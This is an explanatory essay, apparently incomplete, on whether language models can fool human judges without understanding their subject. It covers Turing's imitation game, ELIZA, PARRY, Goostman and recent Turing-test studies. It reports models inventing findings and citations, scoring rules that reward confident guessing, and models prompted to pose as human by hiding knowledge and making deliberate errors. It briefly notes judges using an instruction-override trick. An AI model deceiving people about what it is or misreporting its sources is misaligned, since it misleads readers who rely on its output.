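# Whether a Language Model Can Fool a Human Judge Without Understanding Its Subject

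## What does it mean to fool a judge without understanding?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes by continuing text. It can produce grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject. A person who writes that fluently about tax law or tides usually knows something about it, so readers tend to take fluency as a sign of knowledge. People have long disagreed about whether readers should do the same with machines. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which people question a machine by text. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about how much it proves when the machine convinces its judge. A judge (Turing wrote "interrogator") is anyone who questions a source or reads its text and must decide who or what produced it, or whether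 it is right.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a study in April 2026. According to the summary, the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the study with Kirsten Jack in 2018. They had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what participants knew and thought about environmental change. They never looked at memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and Illingworth writes that he caught the error "only because the paper is mine". He adds that newer models have served him much better. They rarely invent references, and the errors he now finds are mostly summaries that overstate their sources.

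The satisfied reader in that story is hypothetical. Illingworth would have been that reader if he had asked about somebody else's paper. A case from Australia has both a satisfied reader and one who spotted the problem. In July 2025 a government department published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had paid $290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, came to a passage that credited a professor of constitutional law with a book he had never heard of, on a topic outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that he told the Associated Press he knew at once the book was either an AI's invention or "the world's best kept secret". Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong but maintained that the findings stood. Its revised version disclosed the use of an OpenAI system and dropped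 a fabricated quotation from a judge. The department's staff had presumably read the same pages and found them good enough to publish, but Rudge also knew who writes what in Australian public law.

### How a language model produces text

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the real continuation more probable. To write, the finished model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in pretraining labels a sentence as true or false. The model is given "only positive examples of fluent language", according to OpenAI's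 *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

There is reason to expect a language model to be more fluent than accurate when it writes about rare and arbitrary facts. Spelling and the pairing of brackets follow regular patterns, so with enough training text a model stops getting them wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and if the date appears once or never in the training data, the model has little to go on. It may still give a date, because a date is what normally follows the question. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, they got three different titles, all wrong. This does not imply that models lack knowledge in general, since much of what people know about grammar, physics or law appears as regularities in text.

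A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on ratings. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people through online work platforms to rate the model's outputs and used their ratings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. It then adjusted the language model towards responses that score highly, a method it set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Some ratings now come from models. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution*, a post from January 2026, that Claude now ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train its successors.

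When people rate a model's answers during training, they act as its judges. Raters who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one will reward both, and the model will drift towards whatever they like. Automatic scoring can do similar damage. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores higher when only correct answers count, although it gave false answers almost three times as often.

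### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who knows them only as X and Y, sends them typed questions, and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as when the man played. This is the imitation game, or Turing test. Typing hides the players' voices, and the judge may ask about anything but cannot demand a practical demonstration. Turing called the players "witnesses", a convenient word for any human or machine that a judge questions.

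The best-known figure in Turing's paper comes from his forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so a machine that only just fulfilled this forecast would still lose seven rounds in ten. *Who are you?* (2026) and *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), by Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, both separate the forecast from the criterion for success. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues hold that a machine passes if judges do no better against it than against a man imitating a woman. They blame confusion on this point for the 2014 announcement that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed. The time limit and the average judge matter a good deal to the forecast. Turing said in a 1952 radio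 discussion that a machine would have no chance for "at least 100 years" if the judge could ask whatever he liked, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Researchers now run the game in several formats, and results from one do not directly apply to another. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a large experiment by Jones and Bergen that used this format, with 284 participants, five-minute rounds, and both conversations side by side on a split screen. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing sketched this format too, in the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), where a jury gives many verdicts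 and sometimes faces a real person. Temtsin and colleagues point out that he set no benchmark for it.

Verdicts from two-party tests, in which the judge questions a single witness, are harder to interpret because they reflect both the judge's skill and any bias toward one answer. A judge who always answers "machine" will catch every machine and misjudge every human. When the judge must choose which of two witnesses is human, a general tendency to suspect witnesses or to see them as human doesn't help.

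Other studies involve no conversation. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), judges assessed answers that people and OpenAI's models had already written, so they could not ask a follow-up question about a doubtful phrase. Neither could the readers of the Deloitte report, nor can most people who meet machine-written text in daily life.

### The oral examination

Turing's paper already addresses the worry that a machine could be fluent without understanding. He was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of his game, without the second player, as an oral examination to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

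He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan. The machine replies that it would, but that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then argues that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds people of Christmas, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

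The examiner changes one thing at a time and asks what follows. A candidate who had memorised a commentary would probably answer the first question well enough but be lost by the third. The examiner also has to know what scanning is. Someone with no ear for metre could ask the same questions but would have to take the answers on trust.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, treats the oral examination as the two-party form of the Turing test. The layout is the same, but an examiner already knows that the candidate is human and is judging what the candidate understands. Rapaport also doubts whether answers like the witness's deserve the weight Turing gave them, because a model's account of why it wrote something may be a story made up afterwards. That is a fair objection to asking a model about its own workings, and he notes that it applies to people as well. It has less force against the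 question about the spring day, since anyone can check the answer by counting the syllables.

### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can be mistaken about who is speaking or about whether the speaker understands the subject, and can make either mistake without the other, whether the speaker is a person or a machine. Understanding a subject here means being able to define its concepts and use them correctly in new cases.

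Judging whether a speaker is human is different from judging whether the speaker understands the subject. Temtsin and colleagues report that in a five-minute two-party test in 2024, judges recognised the human witnesses as human only 67% of the time. Nobody would conclude that the people they misjudged had failed to understand their own conversation. An examiner who passes a candidate who has memorised the answers without understanding them is right that the candidate is human but wrong about what the candidate knows.

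Rapaport describes being misled by a machine himself. He searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the "AI overview" described an actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. He was "rather impressed" until he found that two men share that name. He knew all along that a machine had written the text, so he was mistaken only about its reliability.

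The remaining case is a capable machine that poses as a human. When Temtsin and colleagues prepared OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for the game, they instructed it to pose as a student, to delay its replies as if thinking and typing, and to make "human-style grammatical errors". Suppose that such a witness can explain long division and carry it out on new numbers, and that a judge concludes from its answers that it is a student who understands long division. The judge is right that the witness understands long division and is mistaken only in thinking it is a student.

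A machine may even have to hide what it can do to pass as human. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the questioner asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine's score in the game is therefore poor evidence either way about whether it understands.

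Avoiding each mistake takes different knowledge. In 1952 Turing wanted a jury that "should not be expert about machines", which excludes people who know how programs behave but allows people who know about sonnets. For judging grasp, an expert judge is someone with trained knowledge of the subject under discussion, which a lay judge lacks. Rudge was an expert in this sense, and he didn't need a theory of how AI writes.

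### Four senses of understanding

In his first sample question, Turing asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh. Suppose a machine wrote a good one. People who then ask whether it understands the bridge may mean quite different things.

People may use "understanding" to mean a grasp of the subject that extends to new cases. A machine with this grasp could say what a cantilever is, and then work out which parts of an unfamiliar bridge are cantilevers, or what would happen if one pier sank.

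They may mean that the machine has an internal model of the subject, with parts that correspond to the towers and spans, and uses it to work out its answers. Rapaport says that intelligence requires, among other things, an adequate model of the world, following a definition that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave in 1969. He holds that language models have no explicit model of this kind. He thinks they may form one on their own during training, but says it is unclear whether they use it.

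A third meaning concerns reference. When an engineer writes "the Forth Bridge", the words refer to a particular steel structure that the engineer could visit and point to. Critics doubt that a machine's words refer to anything beyond other words. Rapaport quotes the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in any intention to communicate or any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. He finds this explanation more interesting than their conclusion, since it suggests that different training might provide the missing grounding.

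Jefferson had in mind conscious experience, some feeling that goes with the writing. Nobody knows how to establish whether a machine has such experience. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character Anthropic intends for its model, says that the company is not sure whether Claude has interests that count morally, and that some questions about AI sentience may never be fully resolved. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before playing his game.

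Experiments with judges can test grasp, because grasp shows in the text, which is all a judge sees. But the questions must be new, and the judge must know the right answers and score them instead of guessing who is speaking. Turing's exchange about the summer's day has been in print since 1950, so a model that handles it well today may have been trained on it. Answers can also be indirect evidence of an internal model, since it is hard to see how a system without one could handle many unforeseen questions about a sinking pier, but confirming it requires examining the inside of the network. Judging text cannot settle the dispute about reference and experience, because the sceptics already allow for perfect answers. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument describes a system that gives perfect answers but, he maintained, understands nothing.

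## Can a program that knows nothing of its subject fool people?

Searle's room is a thought experiment, but programmers have built working systems that hold conversations about things they don't understand. When a large neural network gives an impressive answer, an observer can always suspect that it worked something out internally. There is little reason to suspect this of older chatbots, because programmers wrote their rules by hand and anyone can follow a sentence through them. If such a program convinces people, its understanding cannot be the reason.

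### How ELIZA makes a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program builds most of its replies from the sentence the user just typed, following rules in a separate file called a script. The best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) explains the method and prints the script in full. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, has since published the program's code from MIT's archives.

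ELIZA first looks up each word of the user's sentence in a dictionary of keywords, swapping "my" for "your", "me" for "you" and so on as it goes. The largest dictionary at the time held about 50 keywords. A sentence may contain several keywords, so the script gives some of them a rank, and the program tries the highest-ranking one first. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people often have someone specific in mind when they use the word. ELIZA can then reply "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of repeating the whole sentence back.

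Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns that split the sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule has its own reassembly rules, which are reply templates with gaps for some of those parts.

Weizenbaum's sample conversation includes the sentence "My mother takes care of me." After the swaps it reads "your mother takes care of you". The only keyword here with reply rules is "my". The dictionary also contains "mother", but only with a label that marks it as a family word. The first pattern listed under "my" looks for "your" with a family word somewhere after it, and it divides the sentence like this:

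| Part | What the pattern requires | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words, or none | nothing |
| 2 | "your" | your |
| 3 | any words, or none | nothing |
| 4 | a family word | mother |
| 5 | any words, or none | takes care of you |

This pattern has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn. It used "Tell me more about your family" in the previous exchange. The next template is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so ELIZA prints "Who else in your family takes care of you". This sounds like an attentive follow-up, but if the user had typed "My mother is my only living relative" instead, the same rule would have produced "Who else in your family is your only living relative".

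When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you", but it can also use something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the leading keyword, the program stores a reworked copy of the sentence. Early in the sample conversation, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come. ELIZA's most impressive reply comes much later, when she types only "Bullies". The program finds no keyword it can use, so it returns to the stored sentence and asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come.

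Weizenbaum thought the script contained some information about the world. The rule for "everybody" rests on a hypothesis about how people talk, and he had others like it. But this was his own knowledge of conversation, written down in advance, and the script contains nothing about what mothers do or why bullies frighten people.

### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum reported that some people who used ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human, but he gave no figures and had not run a controlled test. Users also wanted to be alone with the program while they confided in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now called the "ELIZA effect". The term covers people who believe that a human is typing and people who know they are using a machine but still feel that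 it understands them.

Weizenbaum's explanation relies on the therapist's unusual position. If a patient says that he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient will not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. He will assume that the question has a purpose, and credit the psychiatrist with whatever knowledge and insight that purpose requires. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies these assumptions himself. Users make the same assumptions about a program that replies with questions, so they keep talking even if the program knows nothing about the subject.

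ELIZA still fools a minority of judges. In the 2024 two-party test that Temtsin and colleagues describe, which also included modern models, judges failed to identify ELIZA in 22% of its conversations.

### PARRY and the uses of paranoia

PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford first described in 1971, simulates a paranoid patient who worries about gangsters and crooked gambling. It is more complex than ELIZA. The program searches each remark for word patterns that its developers classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Insults raise a number for anger, threats raise one for fear, and a third number, for mistrust, rises with both. These numbers and the current topic determine which list of prewritten sentences the reply comes from. If the program finds no match, it responds with a request for clarification, continues with the current topic or brings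 up a new one.

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients*, Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether psychiatrists could tell the program PARRY from a real paranoid patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one patient and PARRY by teletype, a typewriter connected to a remote machine. Colby and Hilf did not tell them that a program was involved, to avoid "irrelevant questions". They then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two interviewees was a computer and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly and 20 did not. They also asked 100 members of a computing society, who they thought would recognize a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

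Both groups did about as well as random guessing, but the samples were small. With 41 replies, the result is compatible with a true success rate among psychiatrists of anywhere from roughly 36% to 66%, so the test may have missed some modest skill. The judges also couldn't ask questions. Colby and Hilf acknowledged this, writing that the ideal judge would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interview in person, and that their program would fail such a test.

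The published transcript shows how much the diagnosis helped the program. When asked how he likes the hospital, the simulated patient says that he doesn't communicate very much with others. That would be a strange answer from most people, but psychiatrists expect a suspicious, withdrawn patient to evade questions. An irrelevant reply is evidence of a machine only if machines give such replies more often than the kind of person the judge has in mind. A reply that would expose a program posing as a travel agent is therefore almost no evidence against one posing as a paranoiac. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing his own simulation of an autistic child, which never responded and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

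### Contests with rules that helped the machines

The annual Loebner Prize contest first took place in Boston in November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The prize committee, which included Weizenbaum, thought that no program had any chance in an open conversation, so it gave each witness a single topic, such as Burgundy wine or women's clothing, and required the judges to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee chose ten judges with no special expertise in computer science from people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. Equipment failures left two human witnesses instead of four, alongside six programs, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven.

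Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average both humans ranked above all the programs, but judges labelled a program human in eight of 60 verdicts. Five of these were for the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub, two were for Colby's new entry, which talked about unhappy relationships, and one was for a simulated seven-year-old. The rules may have caused a couple of these errors. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and exactly two were, so a judge who mistook a human for a machine had to label a machine human. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, said this could have happened in only two cases.

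Weintraub had registered his program's topic as "whimsical conversation". When a judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke, it replied with an old saying about the weather and then, as ELIZA might have, asked why the judge needed to say that he was ready for some fun. Shieber points out that whimsy is a style and not a topic, and that a whimsical program can talk nonsense without seeming to malfunction. He calls the strategy "parry's finesse", after Colby's program, and thinks Weintraub deserved to win for spotting the loophole. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether the program later repeated it. The rules prohibited both this and his next idea, asking the same question several times.

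Shieber's larger complaint is that such a contest rewards the wrong work. He imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever gets highest off the ground. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, so the next year's competitors build bigger springs. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat objected to the topic limits. He told Zimmer (1992) that restricting the questions makes it harder to judge whether something is intelligent.

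Jason Hutchens, whose program won the Loebner Prize in 1996, later judged the imitation game inadequate as a test of intelligence because fooling people "can be very easy to achieve". University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes his article, "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". Yet the best program in 2008 deceived only three of twelve judges, according to Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?*, by a writer who took part the following year as one of the humans. He describes a chatbot that claimed to be happily married and later said it was still looking for love. It had assembled its replies from fragments of stored conversations that made sense individually.

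### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a competition at the Royal Society in London. The university's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), declared that Eugene Goostman was the first program to pass the Turing test, treating Turing's 70% forecast as the pass mark. Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov and his team, poses as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that thirty judges each played a five-minute, three-party game with Goostman and a human, and ten of them failed to identify Goostman as a machine.

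That figure of ten is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the ten judges answered "unsure", which was allowed. The other six called Goostman human, but four of them also called the real person human, although they knew that one of the two was a machine. Only two of the thirty judges got the program and the person the wrong way round.

Goostman's most frequent tactic was to change the subject by asking a question. One judge, an expert on machines and robotics, asked how much it weighed. The program answered that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself, then asked where the judge was from. The judge ignored the question but still decided he had been talking to a person. Warwick and Shah think such questions let the program dominate the exchange, and that it did worse when the judge stayed in charge. They also note that the human witnesses wrote less and were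 often rather dull.

The persona also mattered, perhaps because it gave judges an innocent explanation for the flaws they noticed in Goostman's English. Four of the six who thought it was human recorded it as a non-native speaker. Few of the judges were making allowances for a Ukrainian schoolboy specifically, since in most of the ten conversations Goostman never stated its age and origin together.

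### Judges who are not checking

*From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes how a chatbot fooled Epstein, even though he had directed the early Loebner contests and was editing a book on the Turing test. He met "Ivana" through an online dating service, and they corresponded for nearly four months. She sent warm letters in poor English about her mother and her friends. After a while he noticed that she ignored specific remarks, such as a comment about Vladimir Putin, and that she described a walk in the park on a day when her city had heavy snow and a temperature of 12 degrees Fahrenheit. He finally sent her a line of random letters signed "With love", and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

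Epstein concluded that he had been writing to a chatbot. He never traced its author, and a human fraudster who pasted the same letters to many men would have left much the same evidence. Either way, the letters he received were not responses to what he wrote. He blames Ivana's English, which lowered his expectations, and his own wish to believe in her. Months of writing to her did not protect him, because he tested nothing for most of that time. When he finally did, a single message of gibberish settled the matter. Weintraub had proposed the same trick in 1991.

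In scientific publishing, the judges are supposed to check what they read. In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, graduate students at MIT, wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles computer-science papers from a grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing placeholders with text. A rule might replace "sentence" with "we show that *thing* and *thing* are *adjective*". The program then fills each gap at random from lists until only words remain. It also makes up graphs and references. The resulting papers have the right headings and vocabulary but are meaningless.

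A conference accepted one of these papers that year without reviewing it, then cancelled the acceptance when the students revealed the hoax. Later users either were not joking or did not admit it. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers after the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé identified them as SCIgen's work. Some had appeared in the proceedings of conferences that promised peer review. A computer scientist who read those papers closely would probably not have found them sound. It is more likely that nobody did read them closely, so they are better evidence about the conferences than about how convincing the text was.

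### What happens when the judge presses

An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's article observed that Turing's conditions all matter: the unlimited choice of subject, the unlimited time, the chance to interact, and the judge's knowledge that one witness is a machine. Each of the programs above benefited because at least one of these was missing. PARRY's judges could only read the conversations, and the psychiatrists who asked the questions did not know that a program might be involved. The Loebner committee restricted the subject. Goostman's judges had five minutes to divide between two conversations. Epstein had months and could write about anything, but he did not know that he might be writing to a machine.

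A persona and a habit of returning questions help in all these situations because they give the judge something to do other than insist on an answer. A judge who does insist can usually expose the program quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried a public version of Goostman in the week of the announcement, possibly not the one that had competed. He reports in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and the program replied that it could not choose right now. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, and two questions later it gave the same answer, word for word, for an ant. The persona's poor English and age of 13 don't explain these answers. Veselov himself said that the conditions of the contest had made things simpler and that there had been no scientific breakthrough.

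Weizenbaum had already argued in 1966 that understanding should be tested by whether someone can "draw valid conclusions" from what he hears, not by whether he can keep a conversation going. His example was a man who says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife. A listener who understood would infer that the man might be widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. ELIZA can't make this inference because it discards almost everything it receives.

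A machine can therefore convince some judges, including psychiatrists and an organiser of Turing tests, without understanding its subject. These cases can't settle whether such a program could also survive a long examination by a prepared judge, because none of the programs passed one, and the makers of PARRY and Goostman did not expect theirs to. These programs were weak because a programmer had to foresee each kind of question and write a rule for it. A question about camels will not catch out a language model, which learns its responses from an enormous body of text.

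## Do language models pass as human in conversation?

In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played Human or Not?, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model playing a character. According to *Who are you?*, players correctly identified whether their partner was a person or a machine in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a model. The overall figure is hard to interpret because players could pretend to be machines to mislead each other.

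Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known controlled tests. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 two-party test, in which ELIZA fooled judges in about a fifth of its conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, and real people did so more often. GPT-4o, a later model, reached 77% in a follow-up with students. A judge with only one witness must compare it with their own idea of how people chat, which may be poor. Jones and Bergen therefore moved to the three-party game, where the judge can compare the machine with a real person.

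### The three-party games

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their own university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness they thought was human, how sure they were, and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge saw about four answers from each witness.

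The language models received one of two prompts. The shorter prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied the rules, some recent news, and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. With both prompts, their software delayed the replies to allow for the time a person would need to read and type.

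The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Llama 3.1 is a model from Meta.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
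| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% could mean that judges could not tell the machine from the person, or that they clicked at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to tell these cases apart. If judges had clicked at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games. It won fewer than a quarter, so most judges were paying attention and could spot at least a weak program in this set-up.

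ELIZA is a crude check, though, because a judge who can reject a program from the 1960s may still miss a modest difference between a person and a modern model. Llama with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The students may therefore have had some ability to tell it from a person that the test was too small to show.

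It matters less for GPT-4.5 with the persona, because both groups chose it as the human significantly more often than chance. This means they noticed a difference between the witnesses and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that if people can tell a machine apart from humans this well, it has in one sense failed to be indistinguishable from them. They answer that real people also vary in how human they seem in a chat, and a machine can seem more human than most of them. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

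### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges who would ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In 61% of the five-minute games, the judge made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In half of them the judge asked about feelings, opinions or experiences, or tried a joke. Only 12% included any test of knowledge or reasoning, and that count includes questions about current events. (A game could fall into several categories.)

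Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to tell a model from a person. Models train on large amounts of text about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these tactics worked or whether the people who thought of them were better judges.

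Judges most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, or by how the conversation flowed, but these were not the most reliable reasons. Judges were more often right when they had noticed how a witness handled questions. One complained that a witness "always asks question back", a habit that had worked well for Goostman in 2014. Verdicts based on a gap in a witness's knowledge were also among the most accurate. One judge decided that a witness was human because it "didn't know something that any AI should know".

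To pass as human, a model therefore has to hide most of what it could say. Turing foresaw this for arithmetic, and it now applies to nearly every subject. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying knowledge. He also observes that they could seem human but were less good at working out how to do so on their own. With the shorter prompt to convince the judge, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. It did much better when the prompt specified what kind of person to be.

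Even ELIZA benefited from what judges expect of machines. Some judges who picked it as the human explained that it was sarcastic, or that they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They had learned from recent chatbots to expect machines to be polite and eager to help. So not all of ELIZA's 31 wins came from judges who wrongly thought it understood what they said.

### Judges who only read

If judges mostly make small talk, it may not matter much whether they ask the questions themselves. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) tested this. 111 students played 616 two-party games, and 50 others from the same student population each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The students who asked the questions were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

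This is surprising, because the readers could not ask their own questions or see how long each reply took. An earlier version of the experiment found a gap of 16 percentage points, but its readers came from a different population. Turing's oral examination depends on follow-up questions. The new result doesn't show that these are useless, because the live judges may not have made full use of their chance to ask them, as Rathi and colleagues suggest.

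The readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were not simply trusting. Yet they judged one version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to write informally and make spelling errors, to be human 84% of the time, compared with only 73% for real people. A persona can thus convince both the person having a conversation and people who only read it, as readers of online forums do.

### Did it help to share a campus?

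The undergraduates did better than the online participants against every machine in the three-party games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could draw on common ground, since a student can ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus and recognize a good answer.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Undergraduates were more accurate than online participants with all but one of Jones and Bergen's question types, and one of their largest advantages was on logic and mathematics questions, which have nothing to do with San Diego. They also asked these questions more often, while online participants preferred to ask about emotions or invite the witness to say something taboo.

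The human witnesses may also be part of the explanation, because a judge's accuracy depends on how human the actual human seems. The undergraduates were about 21 on average and the online participants about 39, and the machine's persona was a young person who uses slang. If judges expect a human in a chat window to sound like that, a student would be a stronger rival to the machine than a 39-year-old. Nobody has tested this. Sharing a campus was of limited help to the undergraduates, who still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

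### Fifteen minutes, and no limit at all

Critics of the five-minute game said that four answers per witness is not much. Jones and Bergen responded with a replication of 396 games, each lasting a full 15 minutes, with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Judges did somewhat better against Llama and ELIZA than the online participants in the five-minute games had. The extra time may have helped, but the differences are small enough to be chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a small test in Finnish that also ended in a pass.

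Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 judges each played one game with a human witness and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o. Each judge practised before the game, then sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, and ended the game by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Of the 37 judges, 36 labelled the laptops correctly.

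To set the benchmark for a pass, the same team ran Turing's man-and-woman game with another 37 judges. Only 16 identified the players correctly, and the machine fell far short of that benchmark. The team concludes that claims of a pass are premature and suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier successes.

### Why the results differ

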